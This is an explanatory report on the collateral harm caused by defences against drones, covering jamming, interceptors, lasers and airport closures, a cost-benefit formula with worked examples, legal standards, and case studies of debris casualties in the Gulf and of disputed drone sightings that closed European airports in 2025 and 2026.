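# Collateral costs of defending against cheap autonomous drones

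## How drones are stopped, and who else is affected

A counter-drone system is equipment that detects, identifies or stops drones. Armies use them at the front, and governments now also place them around military bases, airports and stadiums. Most methods affect more than the drone. A jammer that cuts a drone's radio link can also cut the Wi-Fi in nearby houses, and a missile that destroys a drone over a town drops pieces of both on the town. The collateral cost of a defence is the harm or loss it causes to people, services or property other than the drone and its operator. The term excludes the price of the equipment, which can also be high. *Options to Counter Small Unmanned Aircraft Systems*, a Congressional Budget Office (CBO) report, estimates that equipping one typical American base with several layers of defence would cost about $74 million.

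### Three kinds of drone

A consumer quadcopter is a flying camera with four rotors. DJI, the Chinese company that dominates this market, lists its Mavic 4 Pro at 1,063 grams, with a top speed of 25 metres per second (90 km/h) and at most 51 minutes or 41 km of flight on one battery. DroneXL's *DJI Mavic 4 Pro Specs, Price, and FAQ* (2026) gives the American launch price as $2,499. Radio range usually limits how far the drone can fly. At the transmitter power that American rules allow, DJI says the signal reaches up to 30 km over open ground and 1.5 to 6 km in a city with many other transmitters.

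The small piloted attack drone developed from the racing quadcopter. It is called an FPV (first-person view) drone because the pilot wears goggles that show the view from its camera. The pilot flies it into the target carrying a warhead of a kilogram or two. The drone weighs a few kilograms in total and can exceed 100 km/h. Ukrainian crews can use these drones to hit any target within about 10 km of the front line and many important ones further out, according to the Kyiv School of Economics study *Harnessing Ukraine’s Drone Innovations* (2025). Defence Blog's *What Ukraine’s drones really cost* puts the price at around $400.

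A one-way attack drone is a pilotless aeroplane that flies to a target and explodes on it. The standard example is the Iranian Shahed-136, which Russia builds as the Geran-2. *Shahed-131 and 136*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, gives a weight of 200 kg, a speed of 180 km/h, a payload of 20 to 50 kg and a range of 1,000 to 2,500 km. Reed (2026), in *Iran’s Shahed-136 One-Way Attack Drone*, puts the warhead at up to 90 kg, which fits the heavier Russian versions. The upper range figure looks too high, because *GERAN-2 (Shahed-136)* (2025), a page in the Ukrainian military intelligence database War & Sanctions, lists 10 to 12 hours of flight at 150 to 180 km/h, or at most 2,160 km.

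Most estimates of the drone's price range from $20,000 to $50,000, although CSIS's *Calculating the Cost-Effectiveness of Russia’s Drone Strikes* cites one early figure near $80,000 and uses $35,000 in its own calculations. Newer Russian versions with jet engines reach about 500 km/h.

The danger to people underneath a drone depends a good deal on its weight and speed. A Shahed at cruising speed has roughly 750 times the kinetic energy of a Mavic at top speed, not counting the Shahed's explosive.

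### How a drone finds its way

Something has to steer a drone, and what steers it settles which defences can work.

Consumer drones and many attack drones depend on a radio link that carries commands from the pilot and sends video back. The Mavic's link uses frequencies around 2.4 and 5 GHz, the same bands as Wi-Fi. A defender can jam the link by drowning its signal in noise so that receivers lose it. A broadband jammer fills whole bands with noise, while a targeted jammer follows the drone as it hops from channel to channel, leaving more of the band usable for everyone else. A defender can also take over the drone by sending it false commands on its own radio link to land it or steer it away. Takeover requires a weakness in that model's radio protocol, so it works against only some drones.

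A drone that loses its link usually flies home, goes to some other preset point, or hovers, according to CBO. Interference with its controls can also make it crash, according to *Counter-UAS Selection Considerations* (2025), a briefing by the US Department of Homeland Security's Science and Technology Directorate.

Some drones use the mobile phone network. CSIS's *From Shahed to Geran* describes Gerans with phone modems and Ukrainian SIM cards. Since 2025 many have also carried radios that relay messages between drones, so that messages can go through another nearby drone if a link breaks.

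The second way to steer a drone is by satellite navigation (GNSS). GPS, Galileo, GLONASS and BeiDou give a receiver its position and the time, so a drone with a stored route needs no pilot. Jamming works here too, because satellite signals are very faint when they reach the ground. The defender can also spoof the signals, sending false ones that make a receiver compute a wrong position or time, which the autopilot then steers by. As a fallback, most long-range drones carry inertial sensors, which track the aircraft's own movements. KSE Institute reports that the grade of inertial sensor common on drones can usually guide a drone back to base but cannot guarantee an accurate hit.

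Russian engineers have also fitted drones with multi-element antennas, which can block interference from particular directions. According to CSIS, a four-element antenna resists three sources of jamming and an eight-element one resists seven. By the end of 2025 some Gerans had sixteen-element antennas. A Ukrainian Air Force official nonetheless claimed in early 2026 that electronic warfare could neutralise nearly half the Gerans in some night attacks. This is Ukraine's estimate of its own success, but Russia's work on antennas suggests that jamming was causing real losses.

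A third approach relies on an onboard camera. Software compares the camera's view with stored maps or satellite images, or it locks on to a target the pilot has picked and steers the last stretch alone. KSE Institute puts that last stretch at 500 to 5,000 metres, depending on the camera and the software. Because the drone needs no outside signal, jamming and spoofing don't work against it, and only methods that hit the drone itself remain. This is the main change that autonomy brings. Some of this technology is already sold in shops. DJI advertises that the Mavic can remember its route in good light and fly back without satellite signals.

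The last way is to control the drone through an optical fibre. The drone unrolls a thin glass thread that carries commands and video, so there is no radio link to detect or jam. The usual working range is 15 to 25 km, though some teams reach about 50 km, and the spool adds more than a kilogram, according to Ukrainska Pravda's *Drone shortages and severed links* (2026). It is less clear how common these drones are. Norsk Luftvern's *Soft Kill*, an article on a Norwegian air defence site, calls them the dominant type of FPV drone on the Ukrainian front. A Ukrainian officer who runs an analysis section told Ukrainska Pravda that they make up no more than 15% of all drones there. The first claim covers only FPV drones and the second covers all drones, but the officer's figure seems the safer guide, though Russian units appear to use more fibre-optic drones.

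Many drones combine several guidance methods. A recent Geran may have a satellite receiver, inertial sensors, a camera and a live operator, so a defence that blocks one of them may only make the drone less accurate.

### An engagement from start to finish

The first step is to detect the drone. CBO's working figures for detection range against small drones are about 10 km for radar, 4 km for receivers that pick up the drone's radio signals, 3 km for ordinary cameras and 2 km for infrared cameras. Microphones help where it is quiet. These ranges assume good conditions, and buildings, trees and background radio noise shorten them. In one set of government trials described by the DHS Science and Technology Directorate, a rotating radar detected a drone on 67 of 112 opportunities, and the camera working with it did so on 57.

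Next the defender has to identify what the sensor has found. Some sensors detect birds and airliners as well as drones. Most drone activity near critical infrastructure is likely non-threatening and within aviation rules, according to *Suspicious Unmanned Aircraft System Activity Guidance* (2025) from CISA, the US agency that protects such infrastructure. A mistake at this step can lead the defender to act against a hobbyist's drone, a friendly drone or an aircraft with people on board.

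After detecting a drone, the defender has little time to decide how to respond. CBO puts the reach of a fixed jammer at about 2.4 km and that of the radio receiver beside it at about 4 km. A Mavic at full speed crosses the gap in a little over a minute. In that time the defender has to judge the drone's likely intent and what lies beneath and behind it. One option is to find the pilot and ask them to land, which American state and local responders do more often than anything else, according to the DHS briefing. This has almost no effect on bystanders, though a hostile pilot may speed up the attack. An airport can also stop flights, which disrupts passengers' travel even if nobody fires.

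The fourth step is to stop the drone. If its signals offer no way in, the defender has to hit the machine.

Guns, from shotguns to automatic cannon, fire unguided rounds, and some newer rounds burst when they pass close to the target. Norsk Luftvern puts the range of a 30 mm cannon against drones at roughly 3 km. Small drones are hard to hit, and every round that misses falls to the ground.

An interceptor is a missile that a defender fires to destroy an incoming drone or missile. It homes in on the target and usually explodes beside it, and parts of both then fall as debris. CBO notes that most existing missiles are suited to large crewed aircraft up to about 15 km away, and it rates the risk to anyone nearby as high. KSE Institute estimates that a typical surface-to-air missile costs $400,000 to $1,000,000, while the long-range drone it destroys costs at most $200,000.

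That imbalance has pushed defenders towards interceptor drones, which chase the target and either ram it or blow up next to it. Simple models that hunt reconnaissance drones near the front start at $800, according to KSE Institute. Faster models in development for use against Shaheds exceed 300 km/h and can intercept more than 30 km from their launch point. Defence Blog puts the price of a fixed-wing model at about $5,000. Some interceptors have no warhead, and the magazine ESD reports that one American model, the Bumblebee V2, is described as a low collateral damage interceptor for this reason. CBO agrees that the risk is smaller than with missiles but notes that wreckage or the hostile drone's own payload can still land on civilians.

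Nets tangle a drone's rotors. A gun on the ground can fire the net or an interceptor drone can carry it, and some nets have a parachute to slow the fall of a heavy target. CBO says the launcher must be within 300 feet (about 90 metres) of the drone, while the DHS briefing lists reported ranges of up to 300 metres, a figure that may well come from manufacturers. A rigid mesh over a hangar can block drones without launching anything. It seems very unlikely to hurt a passer-by, but it protects only what it covers.

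Lasers hold a narrow beam on one spot until the drone's structure or electronics fail, which takes tens of seconds by CBO's estimate. A beam that misses keeps going and can blind a person or damage a satellite.

High-power microwave weapons emit a pulse of radio energy strong enough to destroy electronic circuits. One pulse can disable several drones at once, regardless of how they navigate, and the newest version of the American Leonidas system reaches about 2 km, according to Norsk Luftvern. The pulse can also damage other electronics in the beam, and the drones fall wherever they are hit. CBO describes both lasers and microwave weapons as still in development in the United States, but ESD reports that the US military already has a 20-kilowatt laser on the Mexican border.

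The last step is to recover the drone or its debris. A downed drone may still hold a live warhead or a damaged battery. Defense Daily's *CISA Issues Guidelines To Lower Risks Of Drone Threats To Critical Infrastructure* reports that CISA has issued advice on handling one safely. A netted drone lands nearby and mostly intact, so investigators can examine it. After a missile hit, the search area can be large, and a jammed drone may have flown to a landing point that only its owner knows.

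### Who else each method reaches

Some harm, such as falling debris, occurs only when a defender acts against a particular drone, so the total grows with the number of drones. Other harm lasts as long as a transmitter is on. A satellite navigation jammer that runs every night along a border, for example, interferes with airliners even on nights when no drones arrive.

Radio interference can also reach much farther than debris, which lands within a few kilometres of the engagement. Radio waves at satellite navigation frequencies travel roughly to the horizon, which is farther away for a higher antenna. The horizon is about 400 km away for an airliner at 10,000 metres, and about 40 km away for a ship with its antenna 20 metres above the water and a transmitter on a 30-metre mast ashore. These are outer limits, because the strength of the interference at that distance depends on the transmitter's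 power and where its antenna points. Even so, a jammer on the ground can affect aircraft far beyond the town it protects.

| Method | Bystanders it can reach | When the harm comes | How far it extends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broadband radio jamming | Wi-Fi and phone users, emergency services on the same bands, other drone pilots | As long as the jammer is on | About 1.5–3 km against drones (500 m for a handheld jammer); weaker interference beyond |
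| Targeted radio jamming | The same people, usually less severely | As long as the jammer is on | Similar |
| Takeover | The pilot of a drone that the defender mistakes for the target; people underneath if it crashes | Each engagement | The range of the drone's radio link, usually a few kilometres |
| Satellite navigation jamming | Air passengers, ships, phone users, neighbouring countries | As long as the jammer is on | At most to the radio horizon: about 400 km for an airliner, 40 km for a ship |
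| Satellite navigation spoofing | The same, plus people in the path of a drone that has gone off course, possibly across a border | As long as the transmitter is on | The same; a diverted drone can fly on until its fuel runs out |
| Guns | People underneath, nearby aircraft | Each engagement | Beyond the gun's effective range of about 3 km |
| Missiles | People underneath, air passengers, neighbouring countries close to a border | Each engagement | 15 km or more from the launcher |
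| Interceptor drones | People underneath | Each engagement | Wherever the interception happens, which for the fastest models can be more than 30 km from the launch point |
| Nets | People directly underneath | Each engagement | Within 300 m of a net gun; wherever the catch happens for a net-carrying drone |
| Lasers | Pilots and air passengers, anyone in the beam, satellite operators, people underneath | Each engagement, while the beam is on | Along the beam, past the drone |
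| Microwaves | Anyone who relies on electronics in the beam, people underneath | Each pulse | About 2 km against drones; weaker beyond |
| Stopping flights | Air passengers | As long as the closure lasts | The airport and the flights that connect through it |

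## How to decide whether a defence costs too much

A defence against drones is worth its collateral harm if people come to less harm overall with it than without it. Writing this as a formula makes it clear which facts matter in a given place. The facts that matter at an airport in peacetime are quite different from those that matter in a city under attack.

### The break-even condition

Suppose N drones arrive in a year, and the defence stops each one with probability p. An interception does harm d on average to bystanders, and a drone that gets through does harm h. The defence also does harm F by running or by raising alarms, which includes interference with airliners' navigation, closed runways and injuries on the way to a shelter.

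Without the defence, the harm is N·h. With it, the harm is

N·[p·d + (1 − p)·h] + F

The defence is worth having if this is smaller than N·h. Subtracting the harm from the drones that get through, N·(1 − p)·h, from both sides leaves N·p·d + F < N·p·h, or

p·N·(h − d) > F

The left side is the number of drones stopped times the harm avoided per drone. If d is as large as h, the left side is zero, and the defence is not justified however many drones it stops.

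The result depends heavily on N, as an example with invented numbers illustrates. Suppose an airport handles 1,000 flights a day with 200 people on each, and a nearby jammer adds a one-in-a-million chance of a fatal crash to every flight. That comes to 0.2 expected deaths a day, so F is 73 deaths a year. Suppose also that a drone that gets through kills two people on average, a drone that the defence brings down kills 0.02, and p is 0.9. The defence then breaks even at about 41 attacking drones a year. An airport far from any war might expect one in ten years. At that rate the defence saves about 0.18 lives a year and causes about 73 deaths, nearly all of them from the added crash risk, since d accounts for only 0.002.

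If 40 drones come every night and the flights continue, the defence stops 13,140 drones a year, and their wreckage kills about 263 people, more than three times F. Wreckage is now the largest harm the defence does, but the defence is still clearly worth having, because total deaths fall from 29,200 to about 3,260. Most of the remaining deaths come from drones that get through, so raising p from 0.90 to 0.95 would save about 1,450 people, far more than eliminating the wreckage would.

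Real values of p can be that high. On 28 February 2026, the United States and Israel attacked Iran, and Iran responded by firing missiles and drones at Israel and the Gulf states. *Iran conflict 2026* (Binnie, 2026) reports that the United Arab Emirates (UAE) announced it had detected 209 drones that day and intercepted 195, or 93%. Some of the other 14 fell into the sea, so h must be an average that includes drones that hit nothing.

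The value of h also has to account for harmless drones, which CISA notes probably make up most of the traffic near critical infrastructure. If one in 500 drones is hostile and a hostile one would kill two people, h is 0.004 deaths per drone. That is below the 0.02 in the example, so a defender who brought down every drone would do net harm no matter how many came. Fixing this mostly requires better identification rather than a better weapon.

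F isn't really fixed either. A defender who switches the jammer on only after a detection incurs F for minutes instead of all year, plus the minutes that false alarms add. Sirens are similar because one siren can cover many drones. The *Indiscriminate Fire Report* (2026), from the Israeli advocacy group Jerusalem Institute of Justice, counts 1,700 projectiles fired at Israel in at least 479 barrages, and the burden of running for shelter grows with the number of barrages.

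Alarms also reduce the other harms. On 17 March 2026, debris from an intercepted ballistic missile killed Ismail Salim Khan, a 47-year-old Pakistani who helped lay electricity cables in Abu Dhabi. In an interview included in Airwars (2026), a watchdog that records civilian harm from public sources, a colleague said Khan was 20 metres from the shelter and the last man outside. The rest of the crew got in safely.

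A planner usually has more than one defence to choose from. To compare two, the planner can work out p·N·(h − d) − F for each and choose the one with the larger result. A jammer may be better than no defence and still be a worse choice than a net that stops slightly fewer drones but does not disrupt airliners.

The formula leaves out deterrence because it treats N as given, but the attacker chooses N. If an enemy decides not to attack because p is high, the defence has prevented harm that no record will show. But a good defence may raise N if the enemy responds by trying to overwhelm it. The Jerusalem Institute of Justice describes an Iranian strategy of saturation, launching so many weapons that the defenders run short of interceptors.

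A total also doesn't show who bears the harm. MEED's *One killed and one injured in drone attacks on the UAE* lists Bangladeshi, Indian, Nepali, Pakistani and Palestinian victims. Foreigners make up most of the UAE's population, so the list alone is weak evidence that debris harms some groups more than others, but people who work outdoors do have further to run to reach shelter. A government that counted only harm to its own citizens would leave out deaths in other countries. On 28 February, debris from an intercepted missile, allegedly Iranian, struck a building in Al-Suwayda in southern Syria and killed four civilians, two of them children, according to Airwars.

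### Two standards of acceptable harm

A defence that killed 100 people to save 101 would pass the break-even condition. Most people would want a stricter test, which could draw on two established standards.

American and European certification rules for large airliners require that any system failure which would destroy the aircraft be "extremely improbable", which regulators interpret as a probability of about one in a billion per flight hour. They derived this figure from the historical rate of serious accidents, which was about one per million flight hours, with system failures causing about a tenth of them. Regulators wanted system failures in new designs to cause no more than one serious accident per ten million flight hours. They assumed that an airliner has about a hundred ways to fail catastrophically, so they limited each to one in a billion.

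The case for this standard in peacetime is strong. Passengers have no say in whether somebody runs a jammer under their flight path, and tiny risks add up over tens of millions of flights a year. In the airport example, cutting the added risk from one in a million to one in a billion per flight reduces F to 0.073 deaths a year, and the defence then breaks even at one attacking drone every 24 years. But the standard does not count the harm the defence prevents, so a regulator who looks only at the jammer's risk will miss the danger of a drone hitting an airliner on approach. It would also be very hard to prove that a jammer meets the standard, because its effect depends on the aircraft, the terrain and how the crew reacts. During a mass attack, the standard would rule out almost every missile and gun.

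The law of armed conflict allows more civilian harm when the military advantage is greater. The main treaty here is Additional Protocol I (1977) to the Geneva Conventions, which defines attacks as violence against the adversary "whether in offence or in defence", so shooting down an enemy drone counts. Its proportionality rule forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. *Excessive collateral civilian casualties and military necessity* treats the rule as customary law, which also binds states that have not ratified the protocol, such as the United States, Israel and Iran. *Indiscriminate Attacks, Proportionality and the Meaning of “Incidental” Civilian Harm*, published by the Lieber Institute, West Point's law-of-war centre, describes the rule as "an upper ceiling" on such harm.

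A government cannot avoid this by saying it acted in self-defence. The Lieber Institute's *In Honor of Françoise Hampson* explains that self-defence has a separate proportionality rule, which limits how much force a state may use. Under that rule, harm to civilians matters only when the state compares its options.

Defenders must also take precautions to protect their own civilians. Article 58 of the protocol requires them, as far as feasible, to move civilians away from military targets, to avoid placing such targets in or near densely populated areas, and to protect civilians under their control from the dangers of military operations. A missile battery is a military target, so in practice meeting this duty depends on where the battery stands, whether the crew can hit the drone over water or empty land, and whether people get a warning in time. A battery that defends a city often has to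 stand close to it, so keeping it away from civilians may not be feasible.

The argument for the armed-conflict standard is that the drones will come whether or not the defenders fire. A crew that held its fire over a city until the risk from debris fell to aviation levels would let the warheads through. In *The Irony of the Iron Dome*, Richemond-Barak and Feinberg (2016) argue for stronger legal protection of defences. They think the law should treat systems like Israel's Iron Dome, which shoots down rockets, as civil defence and encourage their use.

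Nobody has put a number on "excessive", and courts have given little help. Médecins Sans Frontières, in its guide to humanitarian law, calls the case law on targeting "scarce and sketchy". The rule is also awkward to apply to interception, because it weighs civilian harm against military advantage, whereas the point of shooting down a drone over a block of flats is to save civilians. One answer is that destroying an enemy weapon is itself a military advantage. That makes it fairly easy to show that the interception is lawful, but it gives a crew little guidance on when to wait ten seconds for the drone to clear the houses.

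The law of armed conflict applies only during an armed conflict, so an airport in a country at peace falls under the aviation standard. The choice is harder near another country's war, where drones stray across the border and airliners still fly. It seems sensible to use both standards there. Passengers face the same risk from a jammer whoever sent the drone, so the aviation ceiling should govern F as long as civil aircraft are in range. For debris from a drone on its way to a target, the armed-conflict standard is more reasonable. If a defender cannot meet the aviation ceiling, the remaining choice is to close the airspace, which replaces a risk of death with delays.

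### Why the harm is hard to count

All this requires knowing d and h. To estimate them, an investigator has to separate injuries caused by interceptions from those caused by direct hits, but official statements often don't distinguish the two. "Falling debris" may mean fragments of an intercepted drone, pieces of the defender's own missile, or a drone that got through and exploded.

Officials have reasons to misattribute damage in both directions. Calling a direct hit "debris from a successful interception" hides a failure and makes p look higher. Blaming the enemy's drone for damage from a stray interceptor makes d look lower. Officials blamed drones for damage in Bahrain and in the Polish village of Wyryki that later evidence tied to a defender's missile. Neither error changes the casualty total, but both distort the estimate of what would have happened without the defence.

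Moral blame also confuses the break-even test. The Jerusalem Institute of Justice attributes most of more than 7,000 injuries in Israel to fragments, interception debris and the rush to shelter, and holds Iran responsible for all of them. That is defensible as a judgement about who started the attack, but the test requires separating injuries by cause, with those from direct hits counted in h, those from interceptions in d and those from the rush to shelter in F.

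The UAE's figures show how wide the gap can be. By 3 April its defence ministry had counted 2,583 intercepted drones and missiles and 203 people injured. d would be about one injury per 13 interceptions if interceptions caused every injury, and zero if they caused none.

Conflict databases don't necessarily separate harm caused by a defence from harm caused by an attack. ACLED (2026), which logs political violence worldwide, records an attack that a defence prevented as "disrupted weapons use". If the attack causes damage or casualties, ACLED records a strike, even if someone tried to intercept it. Someone injured by debris from a successful interception therefore looks like the victim of a strike, unless a researcher reads the notes on each event. The records are worse for short, intense bombardments. Qadirli (2026), in *Why civilian harm is difficult to measure in short urban air campaigns*,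 points out that event data capture harm best when someone reports deaths at a specific time and place. They tend to miss injuries that worsen later.

### What Airwars can and cannot establish

For each incident, Airwars researchers collect every public claim they can find from officials, news media and social media, and keep each source on the incident's page. They then locate the incident on a map. According to Airwars' *Source Library explanatory note*, each record goes through at least three rounds of review. Researchers can still change it when new information appears.

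The grades describe how far the sources agree. Airwars' *Documenting patterns of harm in Kharkiv* (2023) defines a claim as "fair" if all sources blame one side for the harm, "contested" if they disagree about who was responsible, "weak" if it rests on a single source, and "discounted" if later information disproved it. Records from the Iran war grade the strike and the civilian harm separately. Khan's death is "fair" as civilian harm because the sources consistently reported it, but "contested" as a strike because an Emirati interception brought the debris down. Airwars lists both the Iranian and UAE militaries as suspected of causing the death.

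Airwars originally gave the record of Khan's death a code beginning with IR, for Iran, but by July 2026 it had changed the prefix to DEB, for debris. It made the same change to the record of a 1 April incident in Umm Al Quwain, where pieces of an intercepted drone injured an Indian man near an industrial site. No source named the drone's owner, so Airwars lists the Iranian, American, Israeli and Emirati militaries as suspects. On 3 April, debris injured 12 Nepalese and Indian nationals in the Ajban area of Abu Dhabi. That record still had its Iranian code in late June, even though Airwars noted that the debris might have come from the defender's missile. Anyone who counts debris cases by code should therefore check the date of their copy of the data.

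The new category is an improvement because it lets researchers find most of the cases relevant to d, but it does not establish what happened in each one. For example, an Israeli woman and her son were injured at Etihad Towers in Abu Dhabi on 1 March. The case has a DEB code, although some sources reported a drone strike and others reported falling debris.

A long list of sources can also be misleading. Seven outlets reported one debris incident in Kuwait, but they all appeared to cite the same defence ministry statement, so Airwars graded the claim of harm "weak". That grade is right, and it means that the record for much of the Gulf is only as reliable as the government's account.

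Physical evidence can better identify the source of debris. Khan's colleagues described a chunk about 80 cm long and 1.6 metres in diameter. Interceptor missiles are much narrower, so if the measurement is roughly right, the piece probably came from the Iranian missile. The death still counts towards d, because the interception determined where the piece fell. What would have happened if nobody had fired is a separate question that depends on where the missile was heading.

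The archive alone is also not enough to calculate d, because it includes an incident only if a source reports that civilians died or were injured. The thousands of interceptions that hurt nobody are therefore missing. The Kharkiv rules count damage to buildings only where people were also hurt, so they leave out a warehouse that burned down with nobody inside.

Radar tracks, interception times and locations, and fragments with part numbers would settle most of these cases, but the defending military holds nearly all of this evidence. Gulf governments have also restricted ordinary reporting. They arrested more than 1,000 people in a wartime crackdown on expression, some for sharing content online, according to Amnesty International's *Deadly drone strikes on Bahrain and Saudi Arabia may constitute war crimes* (2026). Amnesty asked Bahrain and Saudi Arabia for information about the attacks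 in March and got no reply.

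## Detecting a drone and closing an airport

Defending against drones can do harm before anyone fires a shot or switches on a jammer. When someone reports a drone near an airport, the usual response is to stop flights, and the person who gives that order often can't tell whether there is a drone. Police spent months investigating some of the largest European closures of 2025 and still couldn't tell whether drones had been there.

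### What the sensors get wrong

Radar measures an object's distance by timing the echo of a radio pulse, and its speed towards or away from the antenna by the change in the echo's frequency. A small plastic drone returns an echo about as strong as a large bird's and often flies at a similar speed. Ordinary air traffic radar filters out small, slow objects to keep birds from filling the controller's screen, so it tends to miss drones too. Specialised drone radar keeps these echoes and detects the flicker that spinning rotors add to them, which is much faster than the beat of a bird's wings. But the flicker is faint and disappears at long range before the main echo does. A balloon can also be mistaken for a hovering drone, as officials in El Paso, Texas, found in 2026.

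Radio-frequency sensors detect the signals between a drone and its pilot and compare them with a library of known signals. A match is good evidence of a drone, since birds and stars don't transmit, and some of these sensors can also locate the pilot. Wi-Fi equipment in the same bands can cause false alarms. Missed drones are a bigger weakness, because a drone that flies a stored route or trails an optical fibre has no radio control link to detect.

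Microphones can detect drones by the hum of their rotors, but only over a short distance. They are especially hard to use at airports, where wind, road traffic and aircraft engines can all hide a drone or sound like one.

Cameras let a person check what the other sensors have found, but at night a distant drone is only a light, like almost everything else in the sky. An observer who doesn't know how far away a light is can't judge its size or speed. Mick West, a writer who investigates UFO reports, lists the usual explanations for mistaken sightings in DroneXL's *Denmark quietly debunks drone sightings* (2025). A reported large stationary drone is often a bright star such as Betelgeuse, a pair of small drones may be distant planes, and a formation may be planes or satellites.

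Training and good weather don't necessarily make a drone easy to identify. On 28 September 2025, soldiers at the Borris training area in Denmark fired 43 rifle shots at a suspected drone. The sky was clear, and the experienced marksmen had watched the object for about five minutes. Witnesses put it at 150 to 200 metres up and said it filled most or all of their rifle sights. Fifteen minutes before the shooting, a flight-tracking site had shown that an earlier sighting was probably an airliner at 2,800 metres. The Danish Defence Command considers it unlikely that the soldiers fired at a crewed aircraft, according to the summary of its own evaluation, *Resume af evaluering af Forsvarets indsats ifm. luftobservationer* (2026). A documentary by the Danish broadcaster DR includes reports that the target was probably a Norwegian airliner on its way to Billund, according to sUAS News' *The Drone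 That Wasn’t* (2026).

### Why most alarms can be false

Most of a very accurate sensor's alarms can be false if real drones are rare. In an invented example, the radar at a quiet airport tracks 2,000 small objects a day, or 730,000 a year. Nearly all are birds, and ten a year are unauthorised drones. The system raises an alarm for 99% of drones and for only one in a thousand other objects. The 99% is generous, because the radar in the American government trials detected a drone on only about 60% of its opportunities.

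The system raises about 10 real alarms and 730 false ones a year, so any given alarm has about a 1.3% chance of being real. If each alarm closed the airport for half an hour, the airport would lose about 370 hours a year. To make half the alarms real, the designers would have to cut the false alarm rate from one in a thousand objects to about one in 74,000.

A second sensor greatly reduces false alarms. Suppose a camera operator checks each alarm, confirms 90% of the real drones and wrongly confirms 2% of the other objects. That leaves about 9 real alarms and 15 false ones, so 38% are real and the airport closes for about 12 hours a year. However, the two sensors together miss 11% of drones, compared with 1% for the radar alone. The 38% figure also holds only if the objects that fool the radar are no harder than usual for the operator to identify. If the operator wrongly confirms 10% of them,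 only 11% of the remaining alarms are real.

The same radar in a city that faces 40 drones a night would raise about 14,450 real alarms a year and the same 730 false ones, so 95% of its alarms would be real. An alarm may therefore be enough reason to sound a siren in a city at war, but only enough to check again at an airport in peacetime.

### Reports are not incidents

Reports from people have a similar problem, and their number also depends on how many people are looking. Latvia recorded 16 drone-related occurrences in civil aviation in 2024 and 113 in 2025. Latvia's Civil Aviation Agency attributes the rise to better detection of unauthorised flights and does not think safety got worse. Some of the rise could still be real, since nobody knows how many drones the older methods missed, but the figures do not mean that seven times as many drones flew near Latvian aircraft.

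The Danish armed forces had much the same experience. Units sent in nearly 200 reports of objects in the air between 22 September and 6 October 2025, and the number rose as the command put extra soldiers on watch. The evaluation concludes that the reports varied in quality, that some were very probably not drones, and that drones had flown over military sites in several cases. The command had no clear picture of how many drones normally flew there, so it couldn't tell how unusual the two weeks were. At first it filed every report as a "drone incident". On 29 September it switched to a neutral term for an observation in the air, and then began to assess how likely each one was to be a drone.

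Belgium's numbers are harder to interpret. The air traffic control company skeyes counted 46 reports of unauthorised drones in 2025, up from 8 in 2024. It attributes 24 of them to a wave in November and says the situation was back to normal by December. New detection equipment wouldn't explain that fall, because it would have kept working. Either a real campaign of flights stopped, or people watched for drones less often once the story left the news.

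Witnesses also tend to become less certain. Workers on Norwegian oil and gas installations reported 115 drones in 2022, and the police opened four criminal cases. According to Industriminne's *The age of drones*, a prosecutor found that witnesses were much less sure in interviews than in their first reports, although a few who had seen something in daylight stayed very sure.

### What closures have cost, and what investigators found

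Closing an airport is also a defence, and its cost falls on passengers and airlines. The standard example is Gatwick, south of London, which closed for 33 hours in December 2018. The closure caused about €100 million in damage, according to heise online's *DLR investigates drone incidents at German airports*, and disrupted the plans of more than 140,000 travellers, according to Value the Markets' *A drone flyover above Copenhagen Airport prompts concerns*. Sussex Police closed their inquiry in 2019 without finding a pilot or a drone, though they thought some witnesses had seen drones.

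On 22 September 2025, an employee at Copenhagen Airport reported two large drones. She had never seen a real drone, according to an investigation by the Danish outlet Frihedsbrevet that sUAS News describes. The airport stopped flights for almost four hours. IBTimes UK's *Copenhagen Airport Drones* (2025) reports that Flightradar24, a flight-tracking service, counted 109 cancellations and 51 diversions at Copenhagen, and 19 cancellations and 11 diversions at Oslo, which closed the same night. The Copenhagen closure affected about 20,000 passengers, according to TimesLIVE's *Drones that shut Copenhagen Airport flown by ‘capable operator’, Danish police say* (2025).

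The Danish police closed their case nine months later with no suspects, and could neither confirm nor rule out that drones had been there (Jeppesen and Rasmussen, 2026, *Danish police find no proof drones caused Copenhagen Airport shutdown*). According to Frihedsbrevet, investigators told the employee that her colleague's phone video showed a training plane with permission to fly in the area, and that the small darting light was lens flare. Another colleague mistook the police's search helicopter for another drone. Both accounts can be right, because these explanations cover only particular witnesses and the official finding covers the whole night.

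Norwegian police had closed the Oslo case earlier, in November 2025, for lack of evidence. They had interviewed airport staff and reviewed surveillance video but again could not confirm or deny that there had been drones, according to Rasmussen in *Norway police end Oslo airport drone probe, citing lack of evidence*.

Munich Airport closed on two consecutive nights in October 2025. On the first, reports of drones began at about 8:30 p.m. in nearby towns, and flights stopped from 10:18 p.m., according to Munich Airport (2025). On the second, the airport diverted 23 arriving flights, and airlines cancelled 12 more. Another 46 departures were delayed until morning or cancelled, which affected 6,500 passengers, according to Al Jazeera's *Munich airport resumes operations after more drone sightings halted flights* (2025). The next day, airlines cancelled about 170 of more than 1,000 planned take-offs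 and landings, according to Munich Airport.

A police spokesman said at the time that patrols at both runways had made two simultaneous, confirmed sightings. But when a member of the Bavarian parliament asked how many drones the state could prove there had been, the government gave no number. It said it could not rule out that several people had reported the same object or that some had mistaken other aircraft for drones (Bavarian Landtag, *Anfragen zum Plenum zur Plenarsitzung am 29.10.2025*, 2025).

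Brussels Airport stopped flights twice on the evening of 4 November 2025. Airlines cancelled 40 flights, and between 500 and 1,000 people spent the night in the terminal, according to Belga's *Emergency security meeting after drones disrupt Brussels Airport flights*. By April 2026, federal prosecutors had 29 files open on about 40 Belgian incidents and had reached no conclusion on any, as sUAS News' *Pano Investigation* (2026) reports. The defence minister, Theo Francken, had given a newspaper a video of a supposed drone over Brussels Airport that actually showed a police helicopter. Francken later called this painful but maintained, citing Belgium's intelligence service, that some sightings had "no other plausible explanation than a drone", according to torre.news' *Belgium's defense chief stands by €50 million drone scare*. He also argued that a country without detection equipment can't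 be expected to produce physical evidence, which is true, but the lack of evidence doesn't support his case either.

On 15 May 2026 the Finnish authorities expected a Ukrainian attack drone to head for the area east of Helsinki. Others, aimed at Russian refineries, had strayed into Finland in the preceding weeks. The authorities closed Helsinki's airport from 4 to 7 a.m. and told the region's 1.8 million people to stay indoors, as Reuters' *Finland says Helsinki drone threat has ended, reopens airport* (2026) reports. Airlines cancelled about 10% of the day's flights, according to Paddle Your Own Kanoo (2026). The armed forces later said that no drone had violated Finnish airspace. The closure still looks reasonable, because there had been recent cases of real drones with warheads.

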